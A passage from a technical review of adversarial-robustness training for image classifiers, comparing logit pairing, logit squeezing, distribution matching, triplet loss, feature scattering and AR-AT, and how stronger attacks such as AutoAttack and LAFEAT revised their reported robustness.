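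On CIFAR-10, the generalised loss reached 84.80% clean accuracy and 57.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues also tested it in an existing recipe that trains on 20 million generated images and already had a KL consistency term. Replacing the original KL divergence with the generalised loss raised the recipe's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75%, a much smaller gain than the roughly ten percentage points from the extra images.

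## Agreement between logits and the attacks on logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares the logits, rather than the probabilities, of a clean image and its adversarial copy. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that ALP raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Within months, two other groups ran longer attacks on ALP models and found far less robustness than the paper claimed.

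### The pairing penalty

ALP adds a squared distance to the loss of adversarial training. For a batch of $m$ clean images $x_i$ with adversarial copies $x'_i$, and with $f$ now standing for the logits, the objective is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(x'_i) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the cross-entropy on a mixed batch of clean images and their adversarial copies, all with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues had trained on the adversarial copies alone, but Kannan and colleagues got better results from the mixture, which also helped to keep clean accuracy high. PGD finds each $x'_i$ by maximising the cross-entropy, whereas the attacks in VAT and TRADES maximise the disagreement that the penalty measures.

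Suppose PGD changes a photograph $x$ of a cat into an image $x'$ that the model classifies as a dog. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify $x'$ as a cat, but every other cat in the dataset has the same label, so the loss contains no information that $x'$ resembles $x$ more than it resembles a different cat. The pairing penalty adds this information by penalising differences between the logits for $x'$ and $x$. Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that this leads the model to base its logits on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore the perturbation.

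### Logits and probabilities can disagree about agreement

If a clean image has logits $(2, 1, 0)$ and its adversarial copy has logits $(5, 4, 3)$, softmax gives both the probabilities $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$. Their KL divergence, which TRADES penalises, is therefore zero. The squared distance between the logits is $3^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 = 27$, all of which comes from adding 3 to every logit, a shift that doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

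The two measures also differ when the model is very confident. Logits of $(10, 0, 0)$ and $(20, 0, 0)$ both give the top class a probability above 0.9999. The KL divergence between the resulting distributions is about 0.0008, but the squared distance between the logits is 100.

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with a VAT-style penalty on the MNIST handwritten digits. The VAT penalty improved on adversarial training, but ALP did better at several settings, and it also beat the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. They suggested that this might be because the gradient of the KL divergence can become very small, whereas the gradient of the squared distance stays proportional to the difference between the logits. Another possible reason was that pairing gives the clean and adversarial logits the same average, which doesn't affect the probabilities but may change how training proceeds.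 They did not establish which reason, if either, was right.

A small squared distance guarantees a stable decision only if it is small relative to the size of the logits. If the top logit leads the next one by $m$, an attacker has to move the logits by a squared distance of at least $m^2/2$ to change the decision. For $(2, 1, 0)$ the lead is 1 and the minimum is 0.5, which the attacker reaches at $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$. Dividing all of the model's logits by ten changes no decisions, and the same perturbations still fool the model, but the pairing penalty falls by a factor of 100. A model can therefore greatly lower the penalty just by producing smaller logits. The cross-entropy limits this because it is lower when the correct class has a clear lead.

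### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan and colleagues found the first hint of this effect by accident. As a control, they tried clean logit pairing, which uses no adversarial examples. It pairs each clean image with another chosen at random, usually from a different class, and penalises the squared distance between their logits. This penalty conflicts with the classification loss, because correct classification requires images of different classes to have different logits. For random pairs, the average squared distance is twice the total variance of the logits, so reducing it mainly means making the logits similar across all images.

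The control did surprisingly well when Kannan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it reached 39.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. They guessed that the penalty helped by keeping the logits small, which stops the model from becoming overconfident. They tested this with logit squeezing, which drops the pairs and penalises the size of each image's logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone.

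These results suggested that small logits might themselves make a model robust. That would have been useful, because adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training, while squeezing adds almost no time.

### The original results

The main claims for ALP concerned white-box attacks on three datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | PGD steps | Adversarial training | ALP |
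|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | at most 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

ALP's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 72%. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker aims for one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog, and confusing two of those is hardly a failure. They reported the lowest accuracy across a range of attacks and also used targeted attacks to generate the adversarial examples for training.

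Ten steps is few for this budget. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 2/255, so a whole attack could move it by at most 20/255. The permitted range is 32/255 wide, from 16/255 below the original value to 16/255 above it, so a pixel that started at one end could not have reached the other.

### A longer attack on ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. When they raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation program from 20 to 100, accuracy dropped significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At the original budget of 16/255, the targeted attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack,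 which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network also had roughly zero accuracy at this budget.

The attack needed more steps against the ALP model than against the undefended one. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that it was sometimes lower and bumpier near the image in the ALP model. Such bumps mask the gradient. They slow PGD or trap it, so a short attack stops before it finds the adversarial examples.

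They also criticised ALP for departing from the min-max objective. ALP keeps a classification loss on clean images, and its targeted training attacks raise the score of one chosen class instead of maximising the loss on the correct one. A model that resists targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class.

However, the 0.6% figure does not directly refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the ALP paper's figures came from other, unreleased models. The training recipe may also have differed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) objected that the attacked model had been trained with only clean examples in the classification loss, and adversarial copies only in the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues mainly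 recommended ALP with mixed batches.

### Many restarts on three datasets

Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions of ALP and the two methods that need less computation, which Engstrom and colleagues had not examined. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained almost all of the models themselves. They first searched for the PGD step size and number of steps that reduced accuracy the most. Then they ran the attack from many random starting points and counted an image as safe only if every run failed.

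The table shows robust accuracy first under one run of PGD with standard settings, then under the paper's strongest attack. That attack used 200 steps and 10,000 starting points on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 starting points on the other datasets. The CIFAR-10 budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, so all the figures for that dataset are low.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (targeted) |
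|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, mixed batches | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Mixed batches with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
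| Adversarial training, adversarial images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

The methods that need little computation gave almost no real robustness. On MNIST, better step settings alone reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing under attack from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts accounted for the rest of the drop. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. With ten classes, a loss above $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ guarantees a mistake, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, the attack reached a loss that high only from a good starting point, so an attacker with a single run would usually have judged them safe.

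When the classification loss used only clean images, ALP's robustness collapsed on Tiny ImageNet, much as it had for Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet model, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The objection to the earlier test was therefore fair, since the training recipe and the dataset both affect the result. The results still don't support the original claim, however. With mixed batches, ALP raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet, far less than the 24 points reported for ImageNet. When the classification loss used only adversarial images, ALP added 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

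Even the small gains are uncertain. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset, so each of these figures has a sampling error of about one percentage point, and they caution that a distorted loss surface might account for the remaining improvement. The gains can also come with a large loss of clean accuracy. In a further Tiny ImageNet experiment, with untargeted attacks during training and mixed batches, ALP raised robust accuracy from 17.9% to 20.1% but cut clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

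### A weak baseline

The size of the improvement claimed on ImageNet also depended on the baseline, the 3.9% accuracy that Kannan and colleagues got from adversarial training without pairing. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) later trained an ImageNet network on adversarial examples alone, with 30 PGD steps per image and no consistency term. The network had 49.7% accuracy under ten steps of targeted PGD at 16/255.

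Xie and colleagues note that the two systems differ in architecture and implementation, among other things. Architecture probably explains little of the difference in accuracy, since Xie and colleagues used a ResNet-101, and Kannan and colleagues' ALP-trained ResNet-101 had reached only 30.2%. Adversarial training could evidently do far better on ImageNet than 3.9%, and much of ALP's apparent advantage may have come from a poorly trained baseline.

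### How much of the gain is pairing

If ALP does help a little, the help could come from making the two sets of logits agree or from making them smaller. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, tried to separate these effects. They began by expanding the penalty:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\,f(x)^{\top} f(x') + \|f(x')\|^2$$

They interpret the two squared lengths as logit squeezing, applied once to each image, and only the middle term as rewarding agreement. But the middle term also rewards longer logit vectors, and when the two sets of logits are identical it cancels the squeezing exactly. Another of their arguments avoids this problem. If a common factor $\gamma$ multiplies all the logits, the derivative of half the squared distance with respect to $\gamma$ is $\gamma\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2$, so whenever the two sets of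 logits differ, training can reduce the penalty by moving $\gamma$ towards zero.

Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed that ALP shrinks the logits. Their variance on clean test images was 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with ALP. Summers and Dinneen then added logit squeezing to adversarial training, without any pairing, and recovered slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to ALP made it worse, as one would expect if ALP already squeezed the logits enough.

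They went on to build a version with separate controls. It measures agreement by the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, much as TRADES can, and penalises the size of the logits with its own weight. Under ten-step PGD, this scored 1.9 percentage points above ALP. Their final method, which they call LRM, also softens the training labels and blends pairs of training images. They tested it with 1,000 steps of PGD and with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at random nearby points instead of computing gradients:

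| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, no adversarial examples | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| PGD adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP's lead over adversarial training is about three points under PGD, even with 1,000 steps, but only 0.7 points under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP and LRM probably mask gradients in a way that more PGD steps do not reveal, although they still see a real gain. For ALP the evidence of a gain is weak, because they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images and 0.7 points is well within the sampling error. LRM keeps a lead of 2.5 points under SPSA but loses more than seven points of clean accuracy.

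Later work has modified the squared-distance penalty. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) finds that ALP raises robustness but clearly lowers clean accuracy, and replaces it with a penalty on the relative size of the logits instead of their absolute size. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses the absolute distance between logits, without squaring it, for models that must learn to resist new kinds of attack over time. The attacker searches for the perturbation that moves the logits furthest, so the attack increases the same distance that the penalty reduces, as in TRADES. Some defences for few-shot tasks still use ALP.

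### Why smaller logits are not enough

A simple approximation explains what logit squeezing can and cannot do. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treat the logits as linear functions of the image close to $x$. The smallest per-pixel change that moves an image from its correct class $y$ to another class $k$ is then

$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\big\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\big\|_1}$$

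The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. If the lead is 4 and the denominator is 100, the attacker needs a change of 0.04, or about 10/255. Dividing all the logits by ten gives a lead of 0.4 and a denominator of 10, so the required change is still 0.04. Squeezing the logits can help only if it reduces the gradients by a larger factor than it reduces the lead.

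Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both the lead and the gradients, but the gradients much more. They hoped to get the same effect with less computation by using strong logit squeezing and Gaussian noise. The noise was essential, because squeezing alone left 0.00% accuracy under PGD on MNIST. With both, one CIFAR-10 model had 90.5% clean accuracy and 52.3% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

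With 1,000 steps, the squeezed model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, below that of the adversarially trained model under 20 steps. Shafahi and colleagues call this a slight decrease and say that plots of the loss around eight test images show no sign of masking. But they plotted the loss along random directions, which may not cross the region where an attack gets stuck. A drop of eleven points is also large by the standards of adversarial training. The same increase in steps lowered the accuracy of TRADES by less than 0.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' test, and that of adversarial training by 0.1 points in Summers and Dinneen's.

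### Testing a defence that acts on logits

These results show that a fixed number of PGD steps is a poor standard for comparison. Twenty steps were enough for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models but overstated the accuracy of label smoothing by 27 percentage points. An evaluator has to keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling, and also vary the step size and starting point. This is especially important for models trained with a consistency term, because the term directly changes the loss surface that the attack climbs.

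Mosbach and colleagues' attack on MNIST could take two million gradient computations for a single image, with 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) got similar results on the same models from one run of at most 20,000 queries. The attack repeatedly picks a random square region of the image, changes its pixels by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing. On CIFAR-10 it reduced them to 0.2% and 7.2%, but PGD with restarts was still stronger against logit squeezing, reducing accuracy to 1.7%.

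An attack that avoids using a model's gradients can still overestimate its robustness. When Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA once on MNIST, logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy. SPSA follows an estimated slope, so the same bumps in the loss surface can trap it, whereas Square Attack makes large jumps. Summers and Dinneen's SPSA figures for ALP and LRM may therefore still be too high.

Evaluators also need to check the scale of the logits, which can mask gradients by itself. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a developer could exploit this by dividing a normally trained model's logits by a constant, called the temperature, at inference. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from a high temperature during training, but only against untargeted gradient-based attacks, so the result should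 be confirmed with a gradient-free method such as Square Attack.

Croce and Hein's scale-free loss removes this particular problem. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) uses it to test a defence that penalises the variance of the logits and needs no adversarial training. The paper reports 87.64% clean accuracy and robustness close to that of a TRADES model. The penalty closely resembles clean logit pairing, which also acts on the variance. PGD failed against clean logit pairing because it got stuck on local peaks of the loss, and a scale-free loss can have such peaks too. A defence of this kind therefore also has to withstand many restarts and Square Attack.

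## Agreement between internal features

VAT, TRADES and ALP all compare a network's outputs. Other defences compare features, usually those of the penultimate layer, from which the final layer computes the logits. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses this layer because its larger number of activations tends to preserve more information. A ResNet-18, for example, has 512 penultimate features but ten logits on CIFAR-10.

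Mao and colleagues also plotted where attacks move these features. In an undefended network, adversarial truck images misclassified as birds landed in the middle of the cluster of bird images. Adversarial training and ALP separated some of them from the real bird images, but most still lay inside the cluster.

### Similar features, different outputs

Identical features guarantee identical outputs, but a small difference in features can still change the prediction, because the final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and large weights amplify the difference. Suppose a network has two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by $100(h_1 - h_2)$. A clean image with features $(0.51, 0.50)$ gives "cat" a lead of 1. If an attack changes the features to $(0.50, 0.51)$, "dog" leads by 1, even though the two feature vectors have a cosine similarity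 of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that adversarially trained networks resisted perturbations of the image, but that their hidden layers remained highly vulnerable.

Different feature vectors can also produce the same output. The final layer of a ResNet-18 maps 512 features to ten logits, so there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. A penalty on the whole feature vector restricts these harmless changes too.

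Some of the extra directions do affect the output. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports an experiment that kept only the directions in which a robust CIFAR-10 network's features varied most. As more directions were restored, clean accuracy gradually recovered, but robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some directions that help the network classify clean images therefore also help the attacker.

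### Matching pairs or matching distributions

A consistency term can compare each image with its own adversarial copy, as in TRADES and ALP, or compare the statistics of a batch of clean images with those of the adversarial batch. Matching batch statistics is a weaker requirement, because the statistics agree whenever every pair agrees but can also agree when individual pairs differ.

In a batch of two images, a cat might have logits $(2, 0)$ and a dog $(0, 2)$. An attack that swaps their logits makes the network misclassify both images. The clean and adversarial batches have the same mean, $(1, 1)$, and the same covariance, so a penalty on differences in those statistics is zero, even though the squared distance between each image's clean and adversarial logits is 8.

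The best-known defence that matches distributions is adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA), which Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, proposed as a cheap alternative to PGD training. Domain adaptation is the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data, such as photographs, work on another, such as drawings. ATDA treats clean and adversarial examples as two such domains. It trains on one-step FGSM examples, which cover only a small part of what an attacker can do, and relies on the alignment to extend the protection to other attacks. With $k$ classes, the alignment penalty is

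$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|\mu - \mu'\|_1 + \frac{1}{k^2}\,\|C - C'\|_1$$

where $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean logits in the batch, and $\mu'$ and $C'$ are those of the adversarial logits.

Song and colleagues describe ATDA as aligning representations, but its penalty acts on logits. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) describes it as aligning predictions, so ATDA can appear in either category.

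Matching statistics does not ensure that images with the same label end up close together, so Song and colleagues added a label-based term. This term uses a running centre for each class and penalises any image, clean or adversarial, that is not clearly closer to its own class's centre than to the others. It would penalise the swap in the example above. In their ablation experiments, however, matching the mean and covariance accounted for most of the improvement, and the label-based term helped less reliably.

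### How many examples a covariance needs

A covariance matrix of $d$ quantities is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which is 55 for ten logits, 5,050 for the 100 logits of a CIFAR-100 classifier and 131,328 for 512 features. A batch of 128 images has only $128 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ feature values, about half the number of entries to estimate. A covariance matrix estimated from that batch would have zero variance in at least 385 of the 512 directions, even if the features vary in those directions across the full dataset.

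Some of the sampling error cancels in ATDA because the two batches contain versions of the same images. But training on small batches can still make the two estimates match without matching the distributions behind them. Using logits instead of features keeps the matrix small enough to estimate on CIFAR-10, but the problem returns with more classes or fewer images.

*Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) uses a method from domain adaptation instead of explicit statistics. A second classifier tries to tell from the features whether an image is clean or adversarial, and the main network learns features that prevent this.

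### How ATDA held up

Song and colleagues tested ATDA on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 4/255, half the usual limit. Its accuracy under PGD was 58.1%, compared with 49.5% for FGSM training without the alignment terms, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The difference under PGD was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, where ATDA reached 68.6% and FGSM training reached only 7.4%.

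At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that ATDA kept 65.77% accuracy under FGSM but only 8.32% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.74% for a network trained on PGD examples. ATDA had evidently overfitted to FGSM. Its results also depended on incomplete training. On MNIST, a lower learning rate cut its accuracy under PGD from 54.75% to 1.23%, although a lower rate should let training minimise the same objective at least as well. Liu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but unfavourable tuning is unlikely to explain a fall to 8%.

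It is less clear whether the alignment terms help when the training examples come from PGD. Song and colleagues found that adding the terms to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10, again at 4/255, but lowered it by one point on Fashion-MNIST. In a similar test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Liu and colleagues found no gain, and accuracy fell when the terms had more weight. The results are therefore consistent on Fashion-MNIST, which both groups tested, but the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from a single experiment at a small budget. Both papers predate AutoAttack.

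### Pushing other classes away

Mao and colleagues' method, triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), uses labels to control both which features should be close and which should be far apart. Each triplet consists of an adversarial image $x'$, a clean image $x_+$ from the same true class and a clean image $x_-$ from another class. With $h$ for the penultimate features, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; D(h(x'), h(x_+)) - D(h(x'), h(x_-)) + m\big)$$

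where $D$ is an angular distance based on cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the adversarial image is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least the margin $m$.

Suppose an adversarial truck is at distance 0.30 from a clean truck and 0.25 from a clean bird, and the margin is 0.10. The loss is $0.30 - 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.15$, so training pulls the adversarial image towards the truck and pushes it away from the bird. If the bird were at distance 0.60, the loss would be zero and the triplet would not change the network.

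Most randomly chosen images from other classes are far away in this sense, so TLA uses the nearest one in the batch. It doesn't search the entire training set because that would be slow and extremely difficult examples can delay convergence. With random choices instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.03% to 45.55% under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts, and from 86.21% to 81.02% on clean images.

The same-class image $x_+$ is another picture chosen at random, so TLA enforces agreement within a class. This is stricter than matching distributions but does not tie $x'$ to its own clean original. The attack that generates $x'$ maximises only the cross-entropy. The rest of the training loss is the cross-entropy on $x'$ and a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

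In the original tests, TLA reached 50.03% robust accuracy, compared with 45.21% for PGD adversarial training and 45.98% for ALP. Croce and Hein later measured 47.41% for TLA under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Most of the claimed gain was therefore real, though clean accuracy was about one point lower. However, TRADES reached 53.08% in the same evaluation without using features or images from other classes in its consistency term.

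Other defences vary the same idea. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) applies a triplet loss to the output of the last fully connected layer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) adds a second triplet term for the opposite failure, in which an attacker changes what the image shows but the network's answer stays the same. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) also tries to reduce overlap between classes by removing the component of an image's features that points towards its nearest neighbours from other classes.

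### Feature scattering

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduces feature scattering, which uses a distance between distributions to construct attacks without labels. This is intended to avoid label leaking. When an attack uses the correct label, the perturbation can reveal that label, and the network may learn to classify the perturbation instead of the image.

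It measures the distance between the clean and perturbed batches by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto the other:

$$\min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j)$$

Here $c$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the network's outputs for clean image $i$ and perturbed image $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of weight that moves between them, with each image's total weight fixed. The attack perturbs the whole batch in one step to increase this minimum cost. The network then trains on the perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy and no separate consistency term. The compared outputs come from the layer just before softmax, so the "features" in the method's name are in effect logits.

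In the earlier example, where an attack swaps the logits of a cat and a dog, the transport cost is zero because the optimal plan matches the clean cat to the perturbed dog and the clean dog to the perturbed cat. The training attack therefore gains nothing from the swap, even though both images would be misclassified.

Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and much higher robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues. The attacks in AutoAttack gave a very different picture:

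| Attack on the feature-scattering network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 20 steps (original paper) | 70.5% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps (original paper) | 68.6% |
| PGD on the difference between logits, 100 steps (original paper) | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack: PGD on cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 59.12% |
| AutoAttack: scale-free PGD, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 37.29% |
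| AutoAttack: all four attacks | 36.64% |

The final figure is more than seven points below that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than PGD on the cross-entropy did, which is a sign of gradient masking. The choice of target mattered even more. Untargeted scale-free PGD left accuracy at 48.96%, so for many images the attack got stuck when it could have reached another class.

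These results also undermine the original evidence for optimal transport. When Zhang and Wang matched each image only with its own perturbed copy, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 57.5%, compared with 70.5% for optimal transport. But PGD overstated the full method's accuracy by 34 points, so the 13-point difference could reflect stronger masking instead of better protection.

### Attacks that use intermediate features

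An attacker with access to the network's weights can use its features too. LAFEAT, an attack by Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, does this in three steps:

1. Freeze the defended network and train a small linear classifier on the features of each intermediate block.
2. Run a PGD-style attack on a weighted mixture of the logits from one intermediate classifier and the logits of the network itself, trying several weights. If the intermediate classifier already makes a mistake, drop it from the mixture for that step.
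3. Test the resulting images on the original network, and count an attack as successful only if its own output is wrong.

The intermediate classifier provides a usable gradient when the final output doesn't. An attacker may also be able to use its features to find a direction that disrupts every later layer. In most of the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the penultimate block was the best one to attack.

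LAFEAT, an attack that uses internal features, reduced the accuracy of feature scattering to 35.94%, compared with 36.64% under AutoAttack, and that of TRADES to 52.94%, compared with 53.08%. A shorter version, which needed fewer network evaluations than AutoAttack in the worst case, reduced these accuracies to 36.02% and 52.98%. AutoAttack's results were therefore already close to LAFEAT's for these networks, but using internal features made the test slightly stricter.

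LAFEAT's improvement over plain PGD was much larger. One of the defences compared, the prototype conformity loss, tries to confine each class's hidden features to a separate region. Its original paper reported 32.32% robust accuracy, but accuracy fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack and 0.03% under LAFEAT. The network's weak point was six blocks before the output. Separating the classes on training images does not stop an attacker from moving a new image between the regions.

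Yu and colleagues then compared two networks trained on PGD examples, one of which was also trained to classify those examples correctly from its intermediate features. The extra training raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%, while robust accuracy under LAFEAT rose only from 41.05% to 41.26%. They present this as evidence that robust features improve overall robustness, but a gain of 0.2 points from one pair of networks is too small to support that.

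### Features that agree because they carry little information

If a network gives every image the same features, those features agree perfectly but contain no information about the class. Researchers call this collapse, and it is the feature-level equivalent of a classifier that always outputs "cat". A classification loss prevents complete collapse, but the consistency term can still cause partial collapse by removing useful distinctions along with the effects of the attack.

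In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) added a simple feature penalty to the cross-entropy on clean and adversarial images. The clean and adversarial features had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, higher than for any other method they measured. But in a two-dimensional map of the clean features, the classes were less separated than with their final method. The features had at most partially collapsed, since the network still had 82.93% clean accuracy.

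High cosine similarity alone does not show that a classifier will treat two feature vectors alike. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a similarity of 0.98, yet a final layer could easily distinguish them by the second value. A high similarity between the features of an image and those of its adversarial copy is informative only if the features of different images are clearly less similar.

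Waseda and colleagues attribute the poor features to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. For over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the feature penalty opposed the gradient of the classification loss. They traced the conflict to the penalty's pull on the clean features, which moves them towards the damaged adversarial ones, much as TRADES does with clean predictions. Their method, AR-AT, makes three changes:

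- A stop-gradient holds the clean features constant in the penalty, as VAT does with the clean prediction.
- A small extra network, the predictor, tries to predict the clean features from the adversarial ones. The adversarial features then do not have to equal the clean ones directly, which makes training steadier.
- Clean and adversarial images have separate batch normalisation layers during training. These layers rescale features using averages over a batch, and averages over a mixture of the two kinds of image suit neither.

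On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the stop-gradient alone reduced the conflict but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. Separate normalisation alone raised it to 47.96%, and the two together reached 49.30%, with 85.51% clean accuracy. Adding the predictor raised clean accuracy to 87.23% without changing robust accuracy.

With separate normalisation, changing only the normalisation layers can undo the protection. When Waseda and colleagues ran a trained network with the normalisation layers for clean images, keeping all other weights the same, its clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

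Across methods, closer agreement between features did not mean higher robust accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. LBGAT trains the robust network to match the predictions of a separate, normally trained one.

| Training method | Cosine similarity of clean and adversarial features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 0.942 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
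| TRADES | 0.969 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| MART | 0.939 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.924 | 85.00% | 48.85% |
| Simple feature penalty | 0.999 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| AR-AT | 0.945 | 87.82% | 49.02% |

LBGAT had the lowest feature similarity but nearly the highest robust accuracy. The simple penalty gave almost perfect agreement but was less robust than TRADES, which does not compare features.

### Whether a feature term adds to a prediction term

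AR-AT's main advantage over TRADES is in clean accuracy, which was 6.6 to 14.9 points higher across two architectures and two datasets. Its accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0.5 points higher to 2.7 points lower. Averaging the network's weights over training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy above that of TRADES in all four cases, but the TRADES networks did not have the same averaging.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using features. Waseda and colleagues found that TRADES has the same gradient conflict and normalisation problem, and that similar changes to its prediction term improved it significantly. They still preferred features, which they found could reduce the loss of clean accuracy more effectively than logits. AR-AT uses a feature term instead of a prediction term, so its results do not show whether using both would help.

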